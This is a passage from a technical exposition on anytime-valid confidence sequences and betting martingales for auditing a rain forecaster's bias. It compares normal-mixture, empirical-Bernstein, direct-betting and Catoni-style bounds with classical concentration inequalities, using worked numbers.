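*Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs a discrete mixture that stays close to the fixed-time Chernoff bound throughout a finite period that matters to the user. For most applications the normal mixture seems good enough. Howard and colleagues tune it to V = 300 and find that, over about three orders of magnitude, it stays below both the stitched bound and a numerically computed boundary with log log growth. They note that online experiments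 usually run for at least a week, to cover weekly patterns, and very rarely for more than 100 weeks.

The boundary is "unimprovable" only in the worst case. If a forecaster always gives a probability of 0.2 and that probability is correct, the clock V_t = t/4 overstates the variance, and a boundary that uses the true variance can be lower.

### Intervals for the average bias

So far the curves apply to forecasts that are right. To estimate how wrong a forecaster has been, we need a confidence sequence. Formally, this is a sequence of intervals C_t, each computed from the record up to day t, such that

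P(θ_t is in C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ_t is the target on day t, here the average gap between the true conditional probabilities r_i and the forecasts p_i:

θ_t = [(r_1 − p_1) + … + (r_t − p_t)]/t.

The running error S_t differs from tθ_t only by its chance part, the sum of y_i − r_i. Each step of this martingale lies in an interval of length 1, so the normal mixture boundary with V_t = t/4 holds for it however bad the forecasts are. Dividing by t gives the confidence sequence

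S_t/t ± √((t/4 + ρ) log((t/4 + ρ)/(α²ρ)))/t.

We never need to know r_i. The target may be random, since the true probability of rain can depend on earlier weather. Choe and Ramdas use the same mixture boundary for the difference between two forecasters' scores, and give a stitched boundary as the alternative.

With α = 0.05 and ρ = 12.2, the margin is 7.6 percentage points on day 400, 3.9 on day 1,600, 1.7 on day 10,000 and 0.9 on day 40,000. Suppose that by day 400 it has rained on 20 more days than the forecasts implied, and by day 1,600 on 80 more. The estimated average bias is 5 points on both days. On day 400 the interval runs from −2.6 to 12.6 points, so we can't yet tell whether the forecasts are too low on average. By day 1,600 it has narrowed to between 1.1 and 8.9 points, so we can conclude at the 95% level that they are.

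If the target never changed, we could do better by intersecting all the intervals so far. All of them contain the target at once with probability at least 1 − α, so their intersection does too. Darling and Robbins had already noticed this in 1967. For an average bias it is a mistake, because the average moves. Take a forecaster who is 10 points too low for 400 days and then becomes unbiased. The average bias is 10 points on day 400, 1 point on day 4,000 and 0.4 points on day 10,000. If each interval is centred on the true average, they are:

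| Day | True average bias | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 10.0 | 2.4 to 17.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | −1.6 to 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | −1.3 to 2.1 |

Every interval is correct for its own day. But the intersection of the first two intervals runs from 2.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes the day-4,000 average of 1 point, and by day 10,000 the intersection is empty. The tester can infer from an empty intersection that the average has probably moved. One commercial platform for online experiments then discards the earlier data and starts again. Howard and colleagues object that this takes the experimenter from a precise estimate to almost none overnight.

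Because the margin shrinks to zero, the intervals eventually exclude zero for any forecaster whose average bias stays away from zero. Robbins and co-authors called a test with this property a test of power one. It raises a false alarm with probability at most α and detects every fixed bias with probability 1. According to Lai, this property depends on the mixing distribution. Lai showed in 1976 that, for a standard class of models, the intervals shrink to the true parameter if the mixing distribution puts some weight on every open interval of possible parameter values. A single λ puts all its weight on one point, which is why the intervals from the straight-line bound don't shrink in this way.

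The statistician Jerzy Neyman called the theory of these tests "a remarkable achievement". Lai agrees but adds that limits on time and money have made open-ended tests infeasible. Rain forecasts illustrate both views. The two-sided line may never detect a steady bias of 3 points, but with that bias S_t meets the normal mixture boundary after roughly 2,850 days, or just under eight years. With a steady bias of 1 point, it takes about 31,200 days, or 85 years.

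## Bounds that use the variance or bet on each forecast

If a forecaster correctly forecasts 5% every day, each error has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The normal mixture boundary assumes a variance of 0.25 a day, the largest possible for a 0/1 outcome, so it overstates the accumulated variance by a factor of more than five. The boundary grows roughly with the square root of the accumulated variance, so the margin of error for the average bias is more than twice as wide as it should be.

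A tester can avoid most of this waste by using the Poisson case, which takes the variance from the forecasts. Someone estimating the bias can't assume that the forecasts match the true probability r_t, so they have to take the variance from the record.

### Measuring the variance from the record

Howard and colleagues measure the variance with squared errors. Each morning someone writes down a guess z_t of the day's outcome, and the clock is

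V_t = (y_1 − z_1)² + (y_2 − z_2)² + … + (y_t − z_t)².

The guess can be the forecast, the average of past outcomes or the output of any model, as long as it is fixed before the outcome is known. The result is called an empirical-Bernstein bound because it uses observed data in place of the variance that Bernstein's original inequality needs in advance.

Given the past, the expected squared error of the guess z_t is r_t(1 − r_t) + (r_t − z_t)², which is the true variance plus the squared distance between the guess and the true probability r_t. A bad guess therefore widens the interval, but the interval remains valid. If the true probability is 5%, a guess of 5% adds 0.0475 a day to the clock on average and a guess of 10% adds 0.05. A guess of 50% adds exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, the same amount we started with.

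The guesses can come from someone other than the forecaster being audited. In the town where rain depends on yesterday's weather, using the lazy forecaster's constant 0.4 as the guess gives an average squared error of 0.24. An auditor can instead guess 0.7 after wet days and 0.2 after dry ones, lowering the average squared error to 0.18. The interval still covers the lazy forecaster's average bias, and in the long run it is roughly an eighth narrower.

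The proof rests on an inequality due to Fan and co-authors. For 0 ≤ λ < 1 and any x ≥ −1,

exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx, where ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ.

1. The ratio (log(1 + v) − v)/v² increases with v. Comparing its values at v = λx and v = −λ, and rearranging, gives Fan's inequality.
2. Put x = y_t − z_t, which is at least −1, and write d for z_t − r_t, the error in the guess. Then x = (y_t − r_t) − d, and multiplying both sides by e^{λd} gives exp(λ(y_t − r_t) − ψ(λ)(y_t − z_t)²) ≤ e^{λd}(1 + λ(y_t − r_t) − λd).
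3. Take the expectation given the past. The term y_t − r_t averages to zero, which leaves e^{λd}(1 − λd) on the right. This is at most 1 because 1 − v ≤ e^{−v} for every v.

So exp(λ × [sum of (y_i − r_i)] − ψ(λ)V_t) is a test supermartingale, and the methods of the last two sections turn it into linear and curved bounds on the sum of errors. The clock V_t depends only on quantities we can observe.

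The new ψ is larger than λ²/2 because the variance has to be estimated, and some increase is unavoidable. For example, if it stays dry for the first ten days and the guess is always 5%, V_t is only 0.025, although the next wet day will add 0.90. A tester who put this V_t into the normal mixture boundary would lose the guarantee.

With a stitched boundary, Howard and colleagues obtain an explicit 95% confidence sequence for outcomes between 0 and 1. If W is the larger of V_t and 1, its margin is

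[1.7 √(W (log log(2W) + 3.8)) + 3.4 log log(2W) + 13] / t.

The terms outside the square root matter early on, when the record contains few wet days. Later they are negligible.

### The closed formula of December 2025

In Fan's inequality λ sits inside the awkward function ψ, so mixing over λ gives no simple formula. Chugg and Ramdas exchange the two variables. They put the observed error inside ψ and leave the free parameter, ξ, outside it:

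exp(ξ(y_t − r_t) − ξ² ψ(|y_t − z_t|)) has conditional expectation at most 1, for ξ between −1 and 1.

The exponent is now quadratic in ξ, as in the Gaussian case, and a normal mixture cut off at −1 and 1 gives an almost exact closed formula. With the spread they recommend and α = 0.05, let

U_t = 8 + [sum of ψ(|y_i − z_i|)].

The margin is then very nearly (2/t) √(U_t (log 5 + ½ log(2U_t))) and is valid once U_t reaches about 13. Like the bound of Howard and colleagues, it holds when the average bias drifts.

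In their simulations it gives narrower intervals than Howard and colleagues' formula until the sample is extremely large. Once there are roughly 500 to 1,000 observations, it also improves on the closed formula in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), which is derived by choosing a new λ every day.

The bound is weak for rare events. The function ψ(x) is close to x²/2 for small x but much larger near 1, and a guess of 5% gives an error of 0.95 on a wet day. In the 5% example, ψ averages 0.104 a day, over four times half the variance. Deliberately guessing high, at 19%, lowers the average to 0.062, close to the lowest possible. The table gives the margins in percentage points if the true probability is 5% and both clocks advance at their average rates.

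| Day | Variance fixed at 0.25 | Howard and colleagues, guess 5% | Chugg and Ramdas, guess 5% | Chugg and Ramdas, guess 19% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 40,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On day 400, after about 20 wet days, Howard and colleagues' formula is still worse than ignoring the variance altogether.

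### Direct bets

All these processes are exponentials with something subtracted to stop them growing. The bettor in the first section needed no such correction. That bettor's wealth is

M_t = (1 + λ_1(y_1 − p_1)) × (1 + λ_2(y_2 − p_2)) × … × (1 + λ_t(y_t − p_t)),

with each stake λ_i chosen before the outcome y_i.

Wealth stays nonnegative if no factor can be negative. On a wet day the factor is 1 + λ_i(1 − p_i), so λ_i must be at least −1/(1 − p_i). On a dry day it is 1 − λ_i p_i, so λ_i must be at most 1/p_i. At either end of this range, one of the two outcomes would reduce the bettor's wealth to zero. The range runs from −2 to 2 for a forecast of 50%, and from about −1.05 to 20 for a forecast of 5%.

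Direct bets are exactly fair if the forecasts are right. The exponential processes for bounded outcomes are the same kind of bet, except that the bettor discards some of the money. We saw this for Hoeffding's process, and Fan's inequality shows it for the empirical-Bernstein process that uses the forecast as its guess. The left-hand side of the inequality is what the bettor keeps, and the right-hand side is what a direct bet with stake λ would have paid. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) likewise treats the Hoeffding, Bernstein and empirical-Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting.

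Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove a converse. If we assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and have a given conditional mean, every test martingale is a product of this form. For 0/1 outcomes, a bet multiplies wealth by some factor a if it rains and b if it doesn't. The bet is fair if pa + (1 − p)b = 1, and the stake λ = a − b then produces exactly these two factors. The tester can therefore consider only direct bets without excluding any test martingale, and only has to choose the stakes.

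### Every bet is a rival forecast

A stake of 1.05 is hard to interpret, but for 0/1 outcomes we can translate any stake into a probability. Given a forecast p_i strictly between 0 and 1 and a permitted stake λ_i, define

q_i = p_i + λ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

- If it rains, the bettor's factor is 1 + λ_i(1 − p_i) = q_i/p_i.
- If it stays dry, the factor is 1 − λ_i p_i = (1 − q_i)/(1 − p_i).

In both cases the factor is the probability that q_i gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that p_i gave to it. The smallest permitted stake gives q_i = 0 and the largest gives q_i = 1, so q_i is always a genuine probability. Conversely, every rival forecast q_i corresponds to one stake:

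λ_i = (q_i − p_i)/(p_i(1 − p_i)).

M_t is therefore a likelihood ratio, the probability of the whole record according to the rival divided by its probability according to the forecaster. A bettor whose M_t reaches 20 has, in effect, issued forecasts that made the record 20 times as probable as the forecaster's did. The factors of 1.8 and 0.2 in the earlier coin example are such ratios, 0.9/0.5 and 0.1/0.5, and the corresponding stake is 1.6.

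The bettor who staked 1 and −1 against the lazy forecaster was implicitly forecasting 0.64 after wet days and 0.16 after dry ones. The true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, which correspond to stakes of 1.25 and −0.83. With those stakes, the bettor's money would have doubled every 5.4 days instead of every 5.7.

The equivalence also holds for outcomes other than rain or no rain. Ramdas and colleagues show that if a fair bet costs 1 and pays E(x) when the outcome is x, and the forecaster's probability density is p(x), then E(x)p(x) is nonnegative and integrates to 1. It is therefore another density, and E is the ratio of that density to p. A forecast of only a mean, such as the expected fraction of the day with rain, doesn't determine a density. The direct bet is still fair, but the rival distribution it represents depends on which distribution with that mean is true.

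### How fast the money grows

Suppose the forecaster says 5% every day and the true probability of rain is 10%. Staking everything on rain each day maximises expected wealth, which doubles daily. But the bettor loses everything on the first dry day, probably the first day of betting. In 1956 John Kelly, working on communication theory, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Each day's bet multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add up, and their average determines how fast wealth grows over a long record.

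For a forecast p, a rival q and a true probability r, log wealth grows on average by

r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) a day.

Its derivative with respect to q is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = r. So the best bet is the one that forecasts the truth. Here it has a stake of 0.05/0.0475, or about 1.05. It doubles the bettor's wealth on a wet day and reduces it by about 5% on a dry one. The growth rate is

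0.1 × log 2 + 0.9 × log(0.90/0.95) = 0.0693 − 0.0487 = 0.0207 a day.

The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so average log wealth reaches it after about 145 days.

For Hoeffding's process the average growth is 0.05λ − λ²/8. This is largest at λ = 0.2, where it equals 0.005, so reaching 20 takes about 599 days. The other processes fall in between:

| Process | Best λ | Growth in log wealth per day | Days to reach 20 |
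| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct bet | 1.05 | 0.0207 | 145 |
| Poisson case, using the forecast's variance | 0.72 | 0.0201 | 149 |
| Empirical Bernstein, guess 5% | 0.35 | 0.0100 | 299 |
| Hoeffding | 0.20 | 0.0050 | 599 |

Hoeffding's process falls short of the best bet mainly because its stakes are too small. A direct bet with a stake of 0.2 amounts to a rival forecast of only 6% and grows at 0.0084 a day. Hoeffding's process grows 0.0034 a day slower than that because it allows for a variance of 0.25. The Poisson case does almost as well as the best bet, so a tester who wants a ready-made exponential bound for rare events should use it. Estimating the variance makes little sense when the hypothesis already specifies it.

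The advantage of direct betting over Hoeffding's process grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. For small biases, the best growth rate is about (r − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) with direct betting and 2(r − p)² with Hoeffding's process. The first rate is about 5.3 times the second for a forecast of 5% and equal to it for a forecast of 50%.

These are averages, and individual records vary a lot. On day 145 the logarithm of the best bettor's wealth has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Some bettors will have passed 20 times their starting wealth months earlier, while others will have less than they started with.

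### Choosing stakes without knowing the truth

A real bettor doesn't know that the true probability is 10%, and correctly suspecting that the forecasts are too low doesn't guarantee a profit. Against the same 5% forecasts, a rival who says 15% makes money at less than half the best rate, and one who says 20% loses money in the long run. Any rule that sets the stake before the outcome still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, so a poor rule only reduces the test's power.

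One solution is to spread the opening unit evenly over many rivals, one for each constant forecast q between 0 and 1. After t days the bettor's total is at least 1/(t + 1) times the wealth of the best rival in hindsight. This is because the even spread gives each possible number of wet days, from 0 to t, probability 1/(t + 1), and no single rival can give the observed number a probability above 1. The loss in log wealth is therefore at most log(t + 1), so the loss per day becomes negligible as t grows.

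It matters a good deal over a few hundred days. In the 5% example, average log wealth takes about 270 days to reach log 20, instead of 145. If the bettor rules out rivals above 20% and spreads the money over the rest, it takes about 180 days, so knowing roughly where the true probability might lie shortens the wait by about three months.

The alternative is to learn the stake from the record. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a rule they call GRAPA, short for "growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative". Each morning the bettor finds the constant stake that would have produced the most wealth so far, by solving

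sum over past days of (y_i − m)/(1 + λ(y_i − m)) = 0,

where m is the constant mean under test. The bettor then uses that stake for one day. It needs a cap, because if the first day is wet, the best stake in hindsight puts everything on rain, and the next dry day would end the game. Capping stakes at half the permitted maximum means that a single bad day can at worst halve the bettor's wealth.

Solving this equation again every day is slow, so they also give an approximation:

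λ = (average so far − m)/(variance so far + (average so far − m)²).

The stake is large when the average is far from m and the outcomes vary little. For our 5% forecaster, m is 0.05 and the approximate rule settles at 0.05/0.0925 = 0.54, about half the best stake. The approximation requires λ(y − m) to be small, but at the best stake λ(y − m) is exactly 1 on a wet day. With the approximate rule's stake, the growth rate falls to 0.0168, and even a bettor who used that stake from the start would need about 178 days to reach 20. For rare events, the exact rule seems worth the extra computing.

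### From bets to intervals

In a test, the forecast determines the betting odds. To estimate an unknown constant mean μ, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set up a separate betting game for each possible value m of the mean.

1. For every m between 0 and 1, a bettor starts with one unit and multiplies it each day by 1 + λ_t(m)(y_t − m).
2. The interval on day t consists of all m whose bettor still has less than 1/α.
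3. The true mean drops out only if the bettor in the game m = μ reaches 1/α. That game is fair, so by Ville's inequality this ever happens with probability at most α.

The method needs no union bound over the infinitely many games, because only one of them is fair and only that one can cause an error. The same method estimates a forecaster's bias, if it is constant, by using y_t − p_t − c in place of y_t − m in the game for a bias of c.

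Suppose it has rained on 20 of 400 days, and in each game the bettor spreads the money evenly over all rivals, as above. The 95% betting interval for the probability of rain is 2.0% to 10.0%. The normal mixture boundary, which allows for a variance of 0.25, gives an upper limit of 12.6% and doesn't exclude zero, even though it has rained 20 times. With 80 wet days in 1,600, the betting interval is 3.2% to 7.4% and the normal mixture interval is 1.1% to 8.9%. The betting interval extends further above the observed 5% than below it, which makes sense because the variance p(1 − p) is larger for larger p in this range.

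Outcomes between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a day on which it rains, need a different scheme. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas divide the opening unit in two. One part bets that the mean is above m, the other that it is below, and m survives until one of the parts reaches 1/α by itself. Their default stake is

√(2 log(2/α)/(σ̂² t log(t + 1))),

where σ̂² is the variance estimated from earlier days, with a cap that depends on m. The first part's wealth falls as m rises and the second part's wealth grows, so the surviving values always form an interval, and a computer can find its ends by checking a grid. If the stakes depend on m in a more complicated way, as under the approximate GRAPA rule, the surviving set can have gaps, though Waudby-Smith and Ramdas had to construct a special case to produce one.

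In their simulations, these intervals are about as wide as the older kinds for fair coin tosses and much narrower for skewed outcomes with low variance. The next section compares them with classical intervals at a fixed sample size.

Bounds from direct bets assume that the mean is constant. In a product of direct bets, each unknown probability r_i has its own factor, so their average alone doesn't determine the wealth. An exponential process with a fixed λ depends on the r_i only through their sum, so a bound on the process is a bound on their average. If λ changes from day to day, the bound applies to a weighted average instead. Chugg and Ramdas illustrate the problem with 0/1 outcomes whose mean drops from 0.8 to 0.2 a tenth of the way through. Their own interval and that of Howard and colleagues follow the average as it falls, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's closed formula does not. An empirical-Bernstein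 bound is therefore safer for a forecaster whose bias may drift.

### Outcomes with no upper limit

A forecaster may also predict the amount of rain in millimetres, which has no fixed maximum. The bettor can then bet directly that forecasts are too low, but not that they are too high, because with a negative stake enough rain would make 1 + λ(y − p) negative. If outcomes have no lower limit either, a direct bet in either direction could make this expression negative.

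The exponential processes still work if large errors are rare enough, as in the gamma case described earlier. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas, 2026) extends bounds under that condition to errors that multiply vectors, as in regression. But for heavy-tailed outcomes, the expectation of e^{λy} can be infinite for every positive λ, and then the processes have no finite term to subtract.

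If we know only that the conditional variance never exceeds some number σ², an inequality of Dubins and Savage still gives a straight line. The probability that the running error ever reaches a + b × (accumulated conditional variance) is at most 1/(1 + ab), compared with e^{−2ab} under the Gaussian condition. For an error level of 5%, ab has to be 19 instead of 1.5, so a line with the same slope must start almost 13 times as high.

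*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* contains a much better bound, based on an idea that Olivier Catoni published in 2012 for fixed sample sizes. Before exponentiating an error, we damp it with the function

φ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and φ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

Near zero φ(x) is almost equal to x, but φ(100) is only about 8.5. If μ is the true mean, the process that multiplies wealth each day by

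exp(φ(λ_t(y_t − μ)) − λ_t²σ²/2)

is a test supermartingale. The proof takes two lines. For every x, e^{φ(x)} is at most 1 + x + x²/2. Putting x = λ_t(y_t − μ) and taking the expectation gives at most 1 + λ_t²σ²/2, which is at most exp(λ_t²σ²/2). The same argument works with −φ, so the bettor can bet in both directions.

To get an interval, we keep every m for which the sum of φ(λ_i(y_i − m)) lies within

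log(2/α) + (σ²/2) × [sum of λ_i²]

of zero. The sum of φ terms falls steadily as m rises, so a computer can quickly find the two ends. The centre is no longer the sample mean, which a single extreme storm could drag a long way.

The obvious alternative is to compute Catoni's fixed-time interval every day, giving day t a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the error level. In the paper's comparison, the lower limit of this union-bound version rose above zero after 880 observations, compared with 246 for the supermartingale version.

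Even for normally distributed data, whose tails are light, the method's intervals are about as narrow as those from the best bounds that assume Gaussian tails. But the method requires σ², which is difficult to know. The empirical-Bernstein bound could estimate the variance because the outcomes had a known range. Without a range or some other limit on the tails, an extremely rare and large outcome could change the mean by any amount without appearing in the record, so no method can give a useful interval.

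The variance can also be infinite. If the tester knows an upper bound on the average of |y_t − μ|^k for some k between 1 and 2, a modified φ gives intervals whose width shrinks like t^{−(k−1)/k}, apart from logarithmic factors. For k = 1.5, halving the width takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

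## Where these bounds are tighter or looser than classical inequalities

Classical concentration inequalities bound a sum of errors on one day, or up to one day, that the tester chooses in advance. Ville's inequality gives a straight-line bound that holds on every day at once, and this line can exactly match Hoeffding's bound on the chosen day. It is wider than Hoeffding's bound on other days, and wider than bounds from exact methods that use a known sample size.

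### Four classical inequalities

Each inequality in the table bounds the probability that the sum of errors is at least x, when every error has mean zero.

| Inequality | Assumption on the errors | Times covered | Probability bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding (1963) | independent, each in a known interval of length 1 | day n | exp(−2x²/n) |
| Azuma (1967) | mean zero given the past, each between −c_i and c_i | day n | exp(−x²/(2 × sum of c_i²)) |
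| Bernstein | independent, at most 1 in size, with total variance v | day n | exp(−x²/(2(v + x/3))) |
| Freedman (1975) | mean zero given the past, at most 1 in size | every day until the sum of conditional variances exceeds m | (m/(x + m))^(x+m) × e^x |

According to Howard and colleagues, Bernstein proposed his inequality in 1911. Hoeffding noted that his own argument extends to martingales, and Azuma explored that extension four years later.

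Forecast errors are usually dependent, so classical inequalities for independent errors don't apply directly. Hoeffding's inequality extends easily to dependent errors, because Hoeffding's lemma also holds conditionally on the past. The bound exp(−2x²/n) therefore holds for any sequence of correct forecasts. From here on, "Hoeffding's bound" means this version.

Azuma's symmetric limits, ±c_i, are less suitable than Hoeffding's. They give the same bound when every forecast is 0.5, since the errors are then between −0.5 and 0.5. But if the forecaster always says 5%, an error can be as large as 0.95, so c_i has to be 0.95 and the bound on the running error is 1.9 times as wide as Hoeffding's.

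Bernstein's and Freedman's inequalities are tighter than Hoeffding's when the variance is small. Over 400 days of correct 5% forecasts, the variances add up to 19. At an error level of 2.5%, Hoeffding's upper limit for the running error is 27.2, Bernstein's is 13.1 and Freedman's is 13.0. With 50% forecasts, Hoeffding's limit is still 27.2, and the other two are slightly looser at 28.4. Freedman's formula is the one Bennett published in 1962 for independent errors.

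### The line through Hoeffding's bound

Take any day n and height x, and draw the line that starts at x/2 and rises by x/(2n) a day. It reaches x on day n. Measured against the clock V_t = t/4, it has intercept a = x/2 and slope b = 2x/n, so the line-crossing theorem gives

P(S_t ≥ x/2 + xt/(2n) for some t) ≤ e^{−2ab} = exp(−2x²/n).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound on P(S_n ≥ x) as Ville's inequality gives on the probability of ever crossing the line. Ville's bound therefore covers a larger event, since being at or above x on day n is only one way to cross the line. In the running example with α = 0.05 and n = 400, both thresholds are 24.5 on day 400, but only the line covers the other days.

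The line can cover infinitely many more days than Hoeffding's inequality with the same 5% bound because Hoeffding's inequality is loose on the one day it covers. For a fair coin forecast at 0.5, the running error on day 400 is at or above 24.5 with probability about 0.7%, far below 5%. The probability of ever crossing the line is between 4.4% and 5.0%, by the earlier two-sided estimate, so the 5% bound is nearly tight for the line.

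A better-known way to cover more than one day is the maximal version of Hoeffding's inequality. Since e^{λS_t} is a nonnegative submartingale, Doob's inequality applies to it up to a fixed horizon, and the result is

P(S_t ≥ x for some t ≤ n) ≤ exp(−2x²/n).

Here the boundary stays at x until day n and then ends. The line is below it before day n and equal to it on day n. With a horizon of 400 days, the constant boundary is at 24.5, while the line is at 15.3 on day 100 and 18.4 on day 200. If the forecasts are 10 percentage points too low, the running error reaches the line after about 176 days and the constant boundary after about 245.

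The constant boundary is higher because the maximal version in effect subtracts λ²/8 for all n days at the outset, whereas the exponential process subtracts it only for the days that have passed. With n = 400, the constant boundary on day 100 already includes an allowance for chance variation over the remaining 300 days.

Other inequalities cover only late times. In the present notation, one of Blackwell's 1997 results bounds the probability that the average error S_t/t is ever x/n or more from day n onwards, again by exp(−2x²/n). Its boundary is the ray from the origin through height x on day n. From that day on, the line is at or below the ray, and by day 1,600 the line is at 61.2 and the ray at 97.9. Howard and colleagues prove the corresponding results for general ψ, so a single line can replace the classical bound for day n, the constant bound before it and the ray after it.

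### Fixed-time bounds as the lower envelope of the lines

Now plot Hoeffding's bound for every day as a curve. At error level α its height on day t is

h(t) = √(t log(1/α)/2).

The line from a test supermartingale with a fixed λ has height log(1/α)/λ + λt/8. The product of these two terms is t log(1/α)/8 for every λ. Two positive numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, and here that sum is h(t). Every line is therefore on or above the curve h(t) and touches it only on the day for which we tuned the line. The curve is the lower envelope of the lines, which means that its height on each day is the lowest that any of them reaches.

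The same picture holds for Bennett's and Bernstein's bounds when time is measured in rounds. Howard and colleagues show that any line tangent to the fixed-time curve is a valid time-uniform bound at the same α. In general, the fixed-time bound is exp(−mψ*(x/m)), where m is the accumulated variance and ψ*(u) is the largest value of λu − ψ(λ) over the permitted λ. Computing ψ*, the Legendre–Fenchel transform of ψ, amounts to choosing the line that gives the tightest bound at m.

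Applying Hoeffding's bound every day therefore means using a different line each day, which is the same mistake as in the earlier example where a new bettor arrived each day.

The normal mixture's boundary also can't fall below the curve h(t) = √(2V_t log(1/α)). The account with the best λ in hindsight holds exp(S_t²/(2V_t)), so a mixture of accounts can't reach 1/α while |S_t| is below h(t). Mixing many values of λ can bring the boundary close to the curve over a long period.

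### Freedman's inequality without a deadline

Freedman's inequality measures time by V_t, the sum of the conditional variances. This suits forecasts that change from day to day, but the tester can't tell in advance when V_t will pass m. In the town where rain depends on yesterday's weather, V_t averages 72 by day 400. If the tester sets m = 72, there is a roughly even chance that V_t will have passed m by then, and if it has, Freedman's inequality gives no bound for day 400.

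The Poisson ψ removes the deadline. Let u = x/m and choose λ = log(1 + u). The resulting line reaches x when V_t = m, and its slope per unit of V_t is

u/log(1 + u) − 1.

The probability of ever crossing the line is at most (m/(x + m))^(x+m) × e^x, which is Freedman's bound. As with the maximal version of Hoeffding's inequality, the line is below the constant boundary until the clock reaches m, and it continues afterwards.

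For the forecaster who always says 5%, with m = 19 and an error level of 2.5%, Freedman's boundary stays at 13.0 for 400 days and then ends. The line starts at 7.1, reaches 10.0 on day 200 and 13.0 on day 400, and rises to 30.8 by day 1,600. Hoeffding's line at the same error level starts at 13.6, already above Freedman's boundary.

The gamma ψ extends Bernstein's inequality in the same way. The extended bound covers more times, and it does not require the errors to be independent or the total variance to be known beforehand.

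### Five bounds on the same running error

The next table gives two-sided bounds with α = 0.05 for a forecaster who predicts 0.5 every day. The union bound applies Hoeffding's inequality on each day t at error level α/(t(t + 1)), and these levels sum to α.

| Bound | Day 400 | Day 40,000 | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 19.6 | 196 | about 95% on one chosen day |
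| Hoeffding | 27.2 | 272 | at least 95% on one chosen day |
| Line tuned to day 400 | 27.2 | 1,372 | at least 95% on all days together |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 12.2 | 30.4 | 357 | at least 95% on all days together |
| Union bound | 56.0 | 705 | at least 95% on all days together |

The first gap, from 19.6 to 27.2, comes from Hoeffding's use of an exponential bound that must hold for every distribution of errors on an interval of length 1, at every sample size. This puts Hoeffding's limits 2.72 standard deviations from zero instead of 1.96, whether or not we look every day. The normal approximation uses the actual variance and relies on the central limit theorem. For a fair coin it is accurate by day 400, so Hoeffding's limits are too cautious there, and the running error is outside them with probability about 0.6%. More data don't help, because the ratio of the two bounds is 1.39 at every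 sample size.

The linear bound equals Hoeffding's bound on day 400 but is five times as high by day 40,000. The normal-mixture bound, which covers all days at once, is 12% higher than Hoeffding's on day 400 and 31% higher on day 40,000 because the best λ isn't known in advance.

The union bound needs the same assumptions as the mixture and gives the same kind of guarantee, but it is almost twice as wide. The share of the error level it gives to day 400 is about three in ten million, which is far too cautious because S_t hardly changes from one day to the next. Even if a tester knew the test would end on day 400 and gave each day an equal share, the limit would be 44.0. The ratio of the union bound to the mixture bound tends to 2 as the number of days grows. The union bound is lower only for the first 22 days, when neither bound is much use, because on day 22 the union bound is 10.4 and the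 running error of a fair coin can't exceed 11.

The mixture bound is also less tight before the day for which it is tuned. On day 40 it is 41% above Hoeffding's bound, a larger percentage gap than on day 40,000.

No choice of boundary removes all the extra width. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no boundary that is valid for ever can stay within a fixed multiple of Hoeffding's two-sided curve, √(2V log(2/α)). But at the 5% level the iterated-logarithm curve overtakes Hoeffding's only when V reaches e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, so this limit hardly matters in practice. Many paths still cross Hoeffding's curve far sooner.

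Over realistic periods, the mixture bound is moderately wider than the normal approximation. In the table, it is 1.55 times as wide on day 400 and 1.82 times as wide on day 40,000. Howard and colleagues computed a different mixture bound numerically and found that it stays within a factor of two of the normal interval's width over five orders of magnitude in time.

### Simulations with skewed outcomes

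Forecasts of 0.5 are the best case for any bound that assumes a variance of 0.25. To see what happens elsewhere, Howard and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100,000 independent observations, for three distributions. They tuned the boundaries to 500 observations and compared these methods:

- The Hoeffding method puts the largest variance that the range allows into the normal mixture.
- The beta-binomial method is a mixture for the Bernoulli ψ. For each candidate mean, it assumes the largest variance that an outcome with that mean and range can have.
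- The empirical-Bernstein method uses squared errors, with the average of past outcomes as the guess and a mixture boundary in place of the explicit formula given earlier.
- The naive method puts the same squared errors into the normal mixture, as if the errors were normal and their variance known.
- A fixed-time bound for the Bernoulli ψ serves as a baseline that is valid on any one day but not on all days together.

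The Hoeffding method did well with a fair coin. The empirical-Bernstein intervals were only slightly wider, and even the naive method controlled false alarms.

The second distribution was a coin with a 1% chance of heads. Its variance is 0.0099, so a method that assumes 0.25 gives intervals about five times as wide as necessary. The beta-binomial method avoids this because the mean of a 0/1 outcome determines its variance. The naive intervals were so narrow that they excluded the true mean too often. The empirical-Bernstein intervals were nearly as narrow as the beta-binomial ones. In large samples they were only slightly wider than the naive ones, but wide enough to control false alarms.

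The third distribution takes the values −1.408 and 1 with probability 49.5% each and the value 20 with probability 1%. The mean no longer determines the variance. The true variance is about 5.5, but the largest variance compatible with this mean and range is about 28, and the largest compatible with the range alone is about 115. The beta-binomial intervals were therefore too wide as well, and only the empirical-Bernstein method gave tight intervals while controlling false alarms.

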